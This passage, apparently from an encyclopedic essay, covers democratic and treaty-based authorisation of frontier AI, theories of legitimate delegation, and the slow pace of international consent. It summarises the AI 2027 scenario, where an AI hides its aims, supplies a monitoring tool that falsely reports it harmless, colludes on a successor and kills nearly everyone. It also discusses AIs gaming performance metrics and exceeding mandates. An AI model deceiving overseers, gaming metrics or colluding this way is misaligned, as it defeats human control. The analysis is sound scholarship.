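# Democratic and treaty-based authorisation of powerful AI systems, and why international consent is slow

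## What authorising a powerful AI system means

Authorisation of an AI system is a decision, by a body entitled to make it, that permits someone to build the system, release it or give it power to make decisions. Other technologies have long needed similar permission. A medicines regulator licenses a drug before pharmacies may sell it, and a nuclear regulator licenses a reactor before its owner may start it. This approach is a poor fit for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A handful of companies build these models, mostly in the United States and China, but the effects could reach people everywhere, most of whom have no vote in either country. Authorising frontier AI therefore raises the question, rare in drug licensing, of who is entitled to permit a system that could affect everyone, and by what procedure.

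A procedure for authorising a powerful AI system can fail in two ways. It may lack legitimacy, which gives an institution the right to rule, as distinct from the ability to rule well. Or it may be fully legitimate but decide only after the system is already running.

### Building, releasing and giving power to decide

A society can grant or refuse permission separately for building an AI system, releasing it and letting it make decisions.

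Developers train a model by running very large amounts of data through it on specialised chips until it acquires its abilities. They can then keep the finished model on their own computers and give no outsider access, so a licence required only for release would not cover it. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that staff at the two companies doubted whether their strongest models could be released safely. According to Daily Sabah's summary of that reporting, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. If the company is right, a licence required only for release would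 come too late to prevent some of the danger.

Release comes in degrees. OpenAI gave its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners before opening it to the public in July 2026, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI set to launch most capable GPT model after delayed rollout*. A release permit therefore has to specify who may receive the model, in which countries and in what form. The form determines the degree of revocability, which is the practical ability of those who granted a power to take it back. A company that serves a model from its own computers can switch it off, but once a developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone with a copy can keep running it, whatever a regulator later decides.

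An AI system is usually given the power to make decisions by an organisation other than its developer, such as a hospital, a ministry or an army. A ministry can use the same model to draft a letter for the official who handles a benefits claim, or to decide the claim. The model's training and release are the same in both cases, so neither a training permit nor a release permit determines whether the ministry may let it decide claims.

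### Trust handoff and decision handoff

Giving an AI system power involves two kinds of transfer that are easily confused. A trust handoff puts AI systems in a position where they could seize control if they chose to. A decision handoff lets AI systems make the actual decisions, even if a human formally approves them. Either can be small or large, and in a small one "control" may mean only control of one person's project.

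A programmer who lets an AI agent write most of a program makes a small trust handoff, relying on the agent not to plant a security hole that the programmer would never find, though it could. In a large trust handoff, a company might put thousands of copies of a system in charge of the company's network security and of designing the next, stronger system. If those copies had hostile aims, nobody would be well placed to stop them.

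A programmer makes a small decision handoff when he stops choosing how to organise his files and accepts whatever the AI agent proposes. A large one would occur if two governments had their AI systems negotiate a treaty with each other and a human committee approved whatever text resulted. The committee would still sign the treaty, but it would no longer be deciding, because every time it had objected in the past, the system had explained why the objection was mistaken and the committee had given way.

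Either handoff can happen without the other. A system with no formal say over anything may still be able to take over the computers it runs on. A board can be certain that a candidate for chief executive would never lie to it or resist dismissal, and still reject the candidate because it disagrees with where they want to take the organisation. Evidence that an AI system is trustworthy is relevant to the trust handoff, but does not settle whether the system should steer.

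Both handoffs are matters of degree, which weakens the distinction. A firm's employees could wreck it if they all acted together, yet few people would say its owners ever decided to hand it over to them. A president who makes every decision personally, but relies on briefings written by an AI system, has also handed over something, though it is hard to say how much. This complicates any public decision on the matter, because a vote or a permit has to be tied to a specific event. Proposals for AI rules often address this problem by setting a capability threshold, a defined level of AI ability that triggers extra duties or a new decision.

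The idea of a licence is also harder to apply to large trust handoffs. A regulator can withdraw a drug because the drug cannot resist, but after a large trust handoff, withdrawal works only if the AI systems cooperate.

### Regulation, consultation and the routes to permission

Regulation sets rules for conduct, and it can apply to a system that nobody needed permission to build. The commitments that six American companies made under a White House accord also set rules for conduct, although they are voluntary. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These commitments concern how a company monitors its models, and do not require it to wait for anyone else's decision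 before releasing one.

Consultation is advice that binds nobody. The line between advice and decision is easy to blur, and the most useful attempt to draw it comes from Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*. They start from a "unilateral authority", such as a company or a regulator that can decide alone, and grade how much of its power has passed to a democratic process:

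- Level 0: the authority decides alone.
- Level 1: a public process informs the authority, which chose the question and interprets the answer as it likes.
- Level 2: the process produces a decision ready to carry out, which takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance.
- Level 3: the result binds, within what is legally and technically feasible.
- Level 4: binding processes start automatically when a stated condition is met.
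- Level 5: democratic institutions also decide when and how such processes run.

On this scale, consultation is Level 1, and authorisation by the public clearly begins at Level 3. Level 2 is arguable, because the authority can still overturn the public's permission. Real cases have been modest. In Anthropic's 2023 Collective Constitutional AI project, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for an AI system to follow. Anthropic trained a research model on the results, and later used one clause in training a model that it deployed. The exercise was at about Level 1, because the company decided how to use the answers.

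Ovadya and colleagues warn that if the participants are uninformed or unrepresentative, moving to a more binding level only commits everyone to a poor decision. They also note that a binding decision can expire, for example after two years or when a model passes some test, which would suit a technology whose abilities change within months.

Five routes can carry a permission.

| Route | Who decides | Whom it binds | How it is revoked |
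|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | Everyone under the state's jurisdiction | The legislature repeals or amends it; in some states a court can strike it down |
| Approval by an agency | Officials using powers that a statute gives them | The applicant, who must keep to the terms | The agency suspends or withdraws it on grounds set by law |
| Referendum | The voters | The state, where the law makes the result binding; otherwise nobody | A later vote, or the legislature where the constitution allows |
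| Citizens' assembly | A group of residents picked by lot to mirror the population | Nobody, unless an authority has committed itself beforehand | The authority ends its commitment, or a new assembly reopens the question |
| Treaty | States, each by its own procedure | The states that have consented, once the treaty is in force | A state withdraws on the treaty's terms, or all parties agree to end it |

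The routes to authorisation depend on one another. An agency cannot license anything until a statute gives it that power. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that the White House could not lawfully have imposed a mandatory licence in its June 2026 executive order on frontier models without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. The statute must also specify what a licence entitles a developer to do and from when, or a later withdrawal of the licence will end up in court. Citizens' assemblies depend on other bodies even more heavily, since their conclusions have no legal force until some authority gives it to them.

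The harder problem is that no route on the list produces permission from everyone the system affects. Statutes, permits, referendums and assemblies generally apply only within a country's borders. A treaty can cross borders, but under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which governs how states make treaties, it creates neither duties nor rights for a state outside it without that state's consent. A country that hosts a leading developer and stays out of the treaty is as free as before. A treaty that nearly all states had joined would come closest to permission from everyone affected.

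### How a state consents to a treaty

A state consents through several separate acts, which can be years apart. One example is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions.

Governments first send representatives to negotiate and draft a text. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can act for the country because of their office, but other people generally need a document called "full powers" before they may sign.

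The negotiators then adopt the text, which fixes the wording but does not bind any state. The United Nations convention requires all the states that took part in the drafting to agree, so any one of them can block the text. At an international conference, however, two-thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses another rule. The UN General Assembly adopted the test-ban treaty on 10 September 1996, and it opened for signature two weeks later, according to the organisation that promotes the treaty (CTBTO, 2024).

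Signature comes next and usually has little legal effect. *Treaty Signature* (Bradley, 2011) uses the term "simple signature" for one that leaves the state free to ratify or not. According to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, such a signature does not establish consent to be bound. It authenticates the text and shows that the state is willing to continue the treaty process. But until a signatory makes clear that it will not join, it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. For example, a state that had signed a ban on training models above a certain size could hardly claim good faith if it trained a larger one the next month.

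After signature, a treaty goes for domestic approval under each country's constitution. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must agree; elsewhere a parliamentary majority may be enough. This is why signature alone seldom binds a country. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), the interval between signature and ratification gives states time to seek approval at home and pass any laws the treaty needs before they take on obligations abroad. Without it, a minister could commit a country to something its legislature had never discussed. The interval has no general time limit, so a government can sign and then take no further action for decades. Much of the delay that critics of treaties complain about occurs at the one stage where elected representatives get their say, and a faster procedure would have to remove some of that say or move it to another stage.

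Ratification is a state's agreement, after its domestic procedure, to be bound by a treaty it has signed. Even after parliament has voted in favour, the government must deposit a formal instrument with the treaty's depositary, the official who keeps the records, often the UN Secretary-General. A state that did not sign can usually join later by accession, which has the same effect in a single step.

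A treaty binds no state until it enters into force, and its drafters can set the conditions for that. The 1967 protocol on refugees needed six states to join, and the statute of the International Criminal Court needed sixty. The test-ban treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in its annex have ratified it, so any one of them can block it. In January 2024, more than 27 years after it opened for signature, it was still not in force. If a treaty sets no conditions, every negotiating state must consent to be bound before it enters into force. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains this default rule, was adopted in May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980.

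The law of treaties allows faster consent. States may agree that signature alone will bind them, which is common in treaties between two countries and rare in larger ones. They may also apply a treaty provisionally while ratification is pending, though a state can normally end that by giving notice that it does not intend to join. A treaty on AI could use either method, but the states that matter would still have to be willing, and those whose constitutions require a vote would still have to hold one.

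A state may withdraw from a treaty as the treaty provides, or with the consent of all the other parties. If the treaty does not mention withdrawal, a state may leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies that right, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. The notice period keeps a state from quitting immediately to train a model the treaty forbids. But if a treaty gave some permission irrevocably and that proved to be a mistake, correcting it would be slow.

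### Who decides in December 2026

Companies decide most releases of frontier models themselves, but some governments intervene. The United States held up models from Anthropic and OpenAI in mid-2026, though a White House official denied that the later launch of GPT-5.6 amounted to an approval (ARY News, *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze*, 2026). China's government holds a veto over which AI products its citizens can use, according to the James Madison Institute, an American advocacy group. No treaty requires international permission to train a frontier model, release it or give it power to decide. The Council of Europe's convention on AI deals instead with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Proposals are at an early stage. In September, Singapore called for a UN framework convention on AI safety, a treaty that would set general duties and institutions and leave detailed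 rules to later protocols. Its foreign minister thought it was already too late to ask for a pause (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). In November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risks (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, sees little hope for now of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI development.

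## Arguments about whether a people can rightly delegate power to an AI

Delegation means giving another agent the power to decide on one's behalf, within set limits. In a democracy, voters delegate lawmaking to a parliament, which delegates interest rates to a central bank and drug licensing to an agency. Few people think a rate rise is illegitimate because nobody voted for the bank's governor, so the fact that nobody elected an AI system does little to settle whether a people can rightly delegate power to it. The answer depends on which conditions make the older delegations acceptable, and whether those conditions would still be met if the delegate were far more capable than the people who appointed it.

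Rost (2026) examines this question in detail in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. He argues that theories of government have always assumed a rough equality of mind between rulers and ruled, which he calls cognitive comparability. Nobody needed to state the assumption while every ruler was human.

### Four tests of legitimate authority

John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Rulers must justify their use of power by what he called public reason, meaning reasons that citizens can follow and could accept. Suppose an AI system sets a country's immigration quotas and nobody can follow its reasoning. Rost distinguishes two possible explanations. The reasoning may be opaque, meaning that people lack the tools to read it, a problem that better tools would solve. Or it may be incomprehensible,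 meaning that citizens could not understand it even with complete access. A 200-page court judgment is difficult, but a diligent reader can understand it because judge and reader have the same kind of mind. Only incomprehensibility would make Rawls's test permanently impossible to meet. Rost expects a superintelligence's reasoning to be incomprehensible in the normal case, since a system limited to reasoning that people can follow would lose much of its advantage.

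Conitzer's *Ant-Aligned Humans* raises a similar worry by imagining humans who do whatever ants would want, as defined by the ants' own concepts. The humans can help with bridges and defence, which ants understand, but the ants can't give useful guidance on anything beyond that.

Opacity causes problems even when it could be removed. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, if they received warnings about its limits. COMPAS is a simple statistical model, and its workings were secret only because the developer claimed them as a trade secret. The court still could not compel disclosure, and Rost reads the warnings as an admission that the conditions for legitimacy were not fully in place.

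He may be applying Rawls too strictly, though, because Rawls's principle is about the essentials of a constitution. Most citizens couldn't reconstruct a central bank's forecast, but they can follow the reasons for having an independent bank. A country might likewise have good public reasons for putting an AI in charge of something, even if nobody could follow its individual decisions. Those reasons would have to include evidence that the arrangement works, and citizens would have to be able to check that evidence.

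Under Joseph Raz's "service conception", an authority is legitimate if people comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by working things out for themselves. For example, a climber may do better to follow a good guide without understanding why the guide avoids a slope. Authority varies with the subject, so an AI might have it over the dosing of a drug but not over a declaration of war. Raz also excluded matters on which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, and a people may think that its constitution is one of them.

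Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimate AI authority, but it requires people to judge the authority's record independently. That is already hard with central banks, because they change the economy by which critics judge them. A much more capable AI could also anticipate and shape the measures used to judge it. If a ministry judged the AI by hospital waiting times, for example, the AI might shorten the recorded wait in ways no auditor would think to look for.

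David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that knowing better than others gives someone the right to rule them. A dentist may be right that her neighbour should give up sweets, but she has no right to lock his cupboard. By the same reasoning, an AI that predicted the effects of every policy better than any minister would have shown only that it was a good adviser. The Wisconsin court set a similar limit when it held that COMPAS could inform a sentence but not determine it. That limit depends on judges still being able to think the case through for themselves, and Rost doubts that it would hold if the AI were far more capable than they were.

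Estlund argues that superior knowledge does not by itself give anyone the right to rule, but this does not show that an AI could never hold authority. If a people voted to put an AI in charge, its claim to rule would rest on their authorisation rather than its expertise. Whether the vote would be enough depends largely on whether they could later reverse it.

Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere arbitrarily in one's life. The capacity matters even if nobody uses it, so a slave whose master is kind and never gives an order is still unfree. Citizens of a state escape domination only if they share equally in control over those in power. On his account, even a perfectly benevolent AI would dominate people who could not effectively contest its decisions, and a formal right to override it would not help if nobody could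 use that right in practice.

Rawls, Raz and Estlund are mostly concerned with decision handoff, but Pettit's objection applies as soon as there is a large trust handoff, because systems that could seize control have the capacity he describes even if they decide nothing. The objection may rule out too much, since any army could also overthrow its government. Republics manage this risk by dividing command, recruiting soldiers with families among the civilians, and controlling the army's funding. A people would need similar safeguards for AI before it could claim to have delegated power rather than lost it.

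### Six dimensions and three kinds of failure

Rost combines these tests with work on institutions and AI safety into six conditions, and applies them to an imaginary office he calls bounded superintelligent authority. An AI system holds the office and is far more capable than any human institution across most of the work of government. The constitution confines the office to one domain, such as checking that states comply with a treaty, and leaves everything else to national, regional and local governments. Human institutions can suspend, replace or dissolve the office, and must renew its mandate at intervals. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job, so the failures he finds do not depend on hostile AI.

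A proposal must meet every condition. He first applies each one to a human institution, or to a tool that such an institution uses, to show what the condition requires in practice.

| Dimension | Requirement | Existing case | Result for a superintelligent authority | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A defensible ground for the right to rule, beyond superior ability | COMPAS in sentencing | Citizens cannot assess reasons that they cannot follow | Needs new theory |
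| Accountability | Accessible reasoning, a duty to answer for decisions, and sanctions | Central banks | All three parts weaken together | Contingent |
| Corrigibility | Human institutions can correct the system or shut it down | Roman dictators and modern emergency powers | Nobody has shown how to guarantee this for a system able to resist | Contingent, but disputed |
| Non-domination | The governed can contest and direct its conduct | The European Commission | The gap in ability itself creates uncontrolled power | Needs new theory |
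| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government cannot | The EU's "yellow card" | Its mandate keeps growing | Fixable by design |
| Resilience | The wider system survives if it fails | Financial regulation after 2008 | One failure can bring down everything | Fixable by design |

A contingent failure depends on the present state of technology. Corrigibility is the hardest to classify, because a corrigible superintelligence would accept limits that it could overcome. It might do so because it valued those limits, but that would require someone to have already solved the problem of giving AI the right aims. Its design might make escape impossible, but nobody has demonstrated this at that level of ability. If it were too weak to escape, it would not be a superintelligence. Rost also leaves open the possibility that a capable system would conclude for itself that keeping human trust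 is the better way to govern.

Constitutional lawyers already know the kinds of failure that design can fix. Parliaments impressed by an AI's results could vote to extend its mandate to more subjects, and the remedy is a constitution that is hard to amend. The mandate could also grow in a crisis, if the AI acted outside its powers and was forgiven because it succeeded. Crisis rules agreed in advance address this. Finally, the mandate could grow because problems overlap and nobody can say where one domain stops, which calls for an independent body to settle boundaries. To reduce the danger of relying on a single system, Rost suggests several AIs that check one another.

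The European precedent he gives for policing boundaries is not encouraging. National parliaments can object that a draft EU law belongs at national level. If the objections reach a third of the allotted votes within eight weeks, the Commission must review the draft, but it may keep it unchanged. In 2012, twelve parliaments triggered this "yellow card" against a proposed regulation on collective action by workers. The Commission withdrew the text, but it cited a lack of political support among governments and did not accept the parliaments' objection.

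That leaves legitimacy and non-domination. Rost thinks better institutions would not be enough for these, because philosophers have never had to say what justification means when the audience cannot understand it, or what it means to contest a decision when the other side outperforms every challenger.

His most original claim is that the failures share a cause. In human institutions, one check can make up for the weakness of another. A central bank may be secretive about its reasoning, but legislators can question its governor, compare inflation with the target, and appoint someone else. When an AI is far more capable than its overseers, they cannot judge it independently, so they cannot follow its reasons, assess its performance or tell which of its decisions to contest. Legitimacy, accountability and non-domination then fail together. Adding another oversight committee would achieve very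 little if it, like the existing ones, depended on the AI's own explanations.

The classification is less secure than the table suggests. Rost concedes that accountability looks structural once its three parts fail together, although he classifies it as contingent. He also concedes that if the AI's reasoning turned out to be merely opaque, the failure of public reason would become an engineering problem. The classification therefore depends heavily on a forecast of how far people could follow a superintelligence with the best possible tools, which nobody has yet. Partial checking may also achieve more than he allows. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a sudoku, although it is less clear that a foreign policy can be checked in the same way.

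One objection is that the result is built into the premises. If the conditions come from democratic theory, which values reasons everyone can follow and power everyone can contest, then a being defined as smarter than everyone is bound to fail them. Rost replies that a rigged framework would fail every institution, whereas his gives mixed results: central banks largely pass on accountability, COMPAS partly fails on legitimacy, and emergency powers strain corrigibility. This does not fully answer the objection, because a framework could distinguish between human institutions and still be certain to reject anything smarter than a human.

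Rost's other reply is better. He accepts that the framework has democratic commitments, and asks whether each failure exposes a fault in the proposal or a limit of the theory. He thinks the failure on public reason exposes the theory's hidden assumption that the minds involved are comparable. Someone who cares only about results can accept that diagnosis and discard the theory, but Rost also has an argument against caring only about results that uses no democratic premise. Judging whether results are good requires measures, and if only the AI can tell whether the measures capture what people value, its success is no longer independent evidence that the results are good.

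### The consent argument against building superintelligence

These tests apply to an AI that already exists and is about to receive power. A more radical argument is that nobody may build superintelligence until those who would live with it have agreed. Aguirre (2025) makes a version of this argument in *Keep the Future Human*. He argues that superintelligence would be uncontrollable and that building it could not be undone. Control would pass to the machines whether or not people granted it, and every government, including those of the United States and China, would lose control of its own country. He allows that humanity might one day choose to create such systems, but says the choice belongs to "humanity as a whole" and not to companies and nations in a race. At present, he says, nearly all of humanity is left out of the decision. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*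 makes the same complaint in harsher language.

The argument starts from the familiar moral rule that a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult without permission, however good the odds, because the patient bears the risk. A developer who builds superintelligence while thinking it has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone is likewise risking other people's lives without their permission.

Consent works in surgery because a patient can refuse without deciding for anyone else, but nobody can opt out of a world that contains superintelligence. If consent had to be unanimous, one person among eight billion could block the project. Aguirre's phrase must therefore mean a collective decision, and each way of making one has a flaw.

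Counting consent by person treats everyone as equal, but it lets a majority impose the risk on a minority that refused, and China and India alone have more than a third of the world's people. Counting by state can use existing procedures, but it gives Tuvalu, with about ten thousand inhabitants, the same voice as India, and lets governments that no one can vote out consent on behalf of their subjects. Counting everyone affected seems fairest, but nobody can list them all, because they include people not yet born and perhaps conscious AI systems that will exist only if the delegation is approved.

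An important claim survives, though it is weaker than consent. The right electorate, whatever it is, is wider than the boards of a few companies. *The Perpetual Technological Cage* objects that all humanity would share the risks of superintelligence while the United States and China took most of the benefits. One can accept this objection to the present arrangement without knowing how to weigh Tuvalu's vote, just as one can object to a judge trying her own brother's case before anyone has agreed on a replacement.

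A harder question is whether delaying superintelligence also needs consent. Roughly sixty million people die each year. Superintelligence might have saved some of them, but nobody asked them whether they accepted a delay. Aguirre admits that cures would take longer under his policy and calls this "a real cost". He argues that waiting keeps the option open, because almost everyone could still enjoy the benefits later, whereas no one could reverse a catastrophe. But a great many people would die during the delay and never receive those benefits.

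A company that chooses not to train a model needs nobody's permission, even if patients might have gained from it, but a government that forbids the training coerces people and needs authority to do so. The ordinary authority by which it bans other dangerous work is enough, and that has never depended on unanimity. An international ban also withholds possible benefits from people whose governments had no part in it. If every grave and irreversible effect required the consent of everyone it touched, both building and banning would be impermissible, yet the world has to do one or the other. Opponents of building therefore cannot rely on consent alone. They must also argue that building is the more dangerous course, and Aguirre puts most of his effort into that argument.

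### The case for handing decisions to AI

Bentham's Bulldog (2026) takes nearly the opposite view in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian blogger who wrote the essay as a guest of Forethought, a research organisation. He wants AI systems eventually to make most high-stakes decisions, because they could be more virtuous and far more intelligent than people, and fast enough to cope with technical change that is too quick for any human committee. These systems would keep examining moral questions and revise their values when they found a good argument. He thinks permanently fixing today's values would be a disaster, and asks readers to imagine that some past society had permanently fixed its own.

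Much of the argument rests on humanity's moral record. Nearly every society has practised cruelties its members thought normal, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first exception. People also tend to ignore inconvenient moral conclusions. Bentham's Bulldog therefore rejects the compromise in which AI only advises and humans keep a veto. He says that giving an amateur a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would not improve them, and that people would be most likely to veto the advice they most needed, because the errors that survive are the ones they least want to correct.

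The chess analogy fits politics imperfectly because Carlsen and the amateur both want to win and differ only in skill, while people in politics often disagree about the aim itself. When a town must choose between cheaper housing and an old wood, greater skill at reaching a goal does not show whose goal should prevail. Bentham's Bulldog would answer that sufficiently able AIs could discover the right goal if there is one, and otherwise find a fair compromise among human values, but this is a much larger claim than that AIs would be more competent.

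He does not propose to hand over to the systems of 2026. His conditions are demanding:

- Strong evidence that the AIs are not concealing hostile aims, from their conduct when they had the chance to misbehave or from inspection of their internal workings.
- Real ability in moral philosophy, which professional philosophers and specially designed tests could help to assess.
- Willingness to revise their values, and no wish to make the current ones permanent.
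- Preferences that stay stable unless there is a good reason to change them.
- Intelligence equal to the decisions in question, with immense superiority needed before they take over most of them.
- A record of good decisions where less is at stake, such as running a company, followed by a period in which people make the major decisions in consultation with AI.

To prevent one company or government from using the handover to seize power, he suggests an international project, or a rule that AIs from rival developers must agree on a plan before anyone carries it out.

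One objection to delegating power to AIs is that it would disenfranchise humanity. A reply is that keeping power in human hands may disenfranchise far more beings. Bentham's Bulldog expects almost all future beings with experiences to be digital, and cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion of them for every human. If they deserve and receive political rights, they will outvote humans, and the only way to prevent a handover would be to deny them the vote. Another reply is to divide territory, so that people keep control of the solar system and AIs direct the use of more distant resources. Bentham's Bulldog also doubts that taking part in decisions has much value apart from its results. He argues that voters already leave most decisions to representatives, children have no vote, and nobody thinks laypeople must have a say in which cancer treatments researchers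 develop.

The cancer example can support either side, because patients do not vote on which drug works but each may refuse to take it. Voters can similarly remove their representatives, but not the proposed AIs. The argument from numbers is bolder and easier to undermine, because it depends on digital minds having experiences and on AI rulers treating them better than people would. Giving votes to beings that can be copied would also let whoever controlled the copying manufacture a majority. *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, a reply to people who would welcome humanity's replacement, expresses the same concern for minds of every kind but also doubt that AIs would act on it.

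It is unsettled whether a handover of power to AI should be revocable. Bentham's Bulldog says that an early handover should ideally be reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention, but he also asks why it is any safer for humans to hold power that may later pass to AI than for AI to hold power that may later return to humans. A plain answer is that people can hand over power whenever they like, but could recover it only if the AIs let them. According to Forethought's summary of an interview with him, the discussion covered whether people should keep a way back or "tie ourselves to the mast", and whether anyone could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy, given how hard it is to evaluate philosophy beyond one's own level. Rost's difficulty applies here too, because the conditions protect people only as far as they can tell whether an AI has met them.

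### A treaty written by two AI systems

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and others published in 2025, describes a handover of power in which the checks appear to work. In one of its two endings, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds a superintelligence, Agent-5, which secretly has its own aims. Agent-5 gives its overseers a tool for reading its thoughts. The tool is accurate in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. By mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions, but officials almost always accept its recommendations. Sceptics object that AIs wrote the safety arguments, and others reply that nothing bad has happened so far.

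China also has a superintelligence, and the two countries arm against each other on their AIs' advice. In 2029, after much debate in which AIs assist, the governments agree to stop. Under the deal's central term, which the AIs proposed, each country will replace its system with a joint successor, Consensus-1, built to want both nations to flourish. The two AIs design it together, and the old systems are replaced under international monitoring. But the treaty is really a bargain between the AIs. Consensus-1 inherits their aims, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

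The approval looks respectable by the formal standards of treaty-making, since governments agreed and monitors watched the parties carry out the agreement. The US Senate would also have to approve the treaty, but its vote would add little independent judgement because the most powerful members of Congress would by then have been consulting Agent-5 for more than a year.

The simplest reason to deny that this authorised anything is that the governments were deceived. They agreed to a system that would serve their peoples and received one that would not, so they did not consent to the system they got. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may disown its consent if another negotiating state obtained it by fraud. That rule fits this case badly, because America was deceived by its own adviser, not by another state, and no one would be left to bring the claim.

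Suppose instead that Consensus-1 is honest and the treaty is a good one, but officials approve it only because objecting seems pointless. The AI may have answered every objection with arguments the officials could check, until they had no doubts left. Their approval can then count as authorisation, like the consent of a patient who questions a surgeon for an hour before signing. But the officials may have stopped objecting because they could not judge the answers, or because the plan would go ahead whatever they said. Their signatures would then record a decision that someone else had made. Whether they authorised the treaty depends on whether a refusal would have stopped it, and whether they could have told a bad text from a good one.

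In *AI 2027*, approval of the deal came too late. The scenario puts the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future at December 2027, more than a year before the deal. The decisions that mattered came earlier, when OpenBrain's oversight committee gave Agent-5 more autonomy. At about that time, China's leader offered large concessions for a treaty to pause AI development, and most Americans favoured talks, but the president listened to the company and refused. People could still have authorised a proposal made by people then.

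Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, finds the deal between the machines implausible because they are so unequal in power and would find it hard to negotiate. If Gatlen is right, rival AIs might check each other, which would support Rost's proposal for several systems and the rule that AIs from different developers must agree. The objection makes the scenario a worse forecast, but the officials' approval in it would be no better.

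### Acting before consent exists

If permission is meaningful only while people can still refuse, and a treaty takes years, someone may have to act without permission. Defenders of early action appeal to emergency powers, approval after the fact, or a halt that lasts until the public agrees to lift it.

The Roman dictatorship is a respectable precedent for emergency powers. The Senate could arrange for one man to hold full authority for up to six months, provided he preserved the constitution. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. The modern argument for such powers is that a danger may arrive before a legislature can meet, let alone a conference of states. Aguirre's plan therefore begins with the American executive asking companies, on national security grounds, to stop any training run above 10^27 arithmetic operations while it opens talks with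 other countries. Such a pause is easy to lift, and it leaves the larger decision to whoever is entitled to make it.

The later history of emergency rule counts against this. Rost draws on the legal scholars John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino, who argue that the procedures for granting such powers tend to be stronger than those for ending them. A pause justified by security could become a standing power over an entire industry. The risk is much greater when a government uses an emergency to give an AI power. Cincinnatus was only human, the people around him expected him to step down, and he would have been punished for refusing. A superintelligence might face none of those restraints. The need for speed is among the best reasons for handing decisions to AI, but it supports a temporary order to stop far better than it supports a transfer of control.

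People sometimes approve an action after the fact. A neighbour who breaks a window to put out a kitchen fire expects thanks, and the law of agency lets a principal adopt what an agent did without authority, provided that the principal knows the material facts. One advantage of applying this to AI is that people would judge a system they had lived with rather than a forecast about it. This is a sensible way to learn about a system when its release is limited and the company can withdraw it. For example, a legislature could let a ministry use a system for a year, with the permission lapsing unless the legislature voted to renew it.

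The argument that later approval can justify an AI's use of power fails for irreversible actions, because those who would have objected may be dead or powerless, and the rest cannot undo what they are approving. Success also biases later judgement. Rost expects that an AI that exceeded its mandate in a crisis would probably win approval afterwards because its ability had made the intervention work. In *AI 2027*, public trust grows with every quiet week under Consensus-1, while the system waits until it is certain to win. A population that has taken its news and advice from an AI for years is also a poor judge of whether that AI should have come to power.

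Making a halt the default places the duty to persuade on those who would impose the risk. The statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 133,000 people had signed by the time Rost wrote. The best argument for the policy is that it avoids the faults of approval after the fact. People would decide beforehand, while they could still refuse, and a mistaken halt could end the following year. Draft treaties have since tried to turn the idea into law.

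The best argument against a temporary ban is that it may never end. The statement does not define the public whose agreement counts, the majority required, or who would declare that the conditions had been met. The ban could therefore outlast every good reason for it and deprive people of longer or better lives. Bentham's Bulldog is wary of even short-term steps against a handover, because they reduce the chance that it will ever happen. A halt in one country also leaves developers elsewhere free to continue. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo and Larsen now favour a less absolute measure, an agreement among all the major powers to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. That would leave time to ask people, but it would need the consent of the governments now racing to develop it.

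## Models of why agreement takes time

A plan to spread the development of superintelligence over a decade works only if governments agree to it early in that decade. Since the 1960s, economists and political scientists have modelled what slows agreement on constitutions, trade, arms control and pollution. Several of their assumptions fit AI badly.

### The price of a larger majority

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) ask how many members of a group should have to agree before it acts. They imagine someone who chooses the rule before anyone knows who will win later votes, and who weighs two costs. External costs are the harm she expects from decisions that go against her. They fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because she can then block whatever would hurt her. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching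 agreement, and they rise with the number who must consent. The best rule has the lowest total cost, which occurs where requiring one more person's consent would add as much in decision costs as it saved in external costs.

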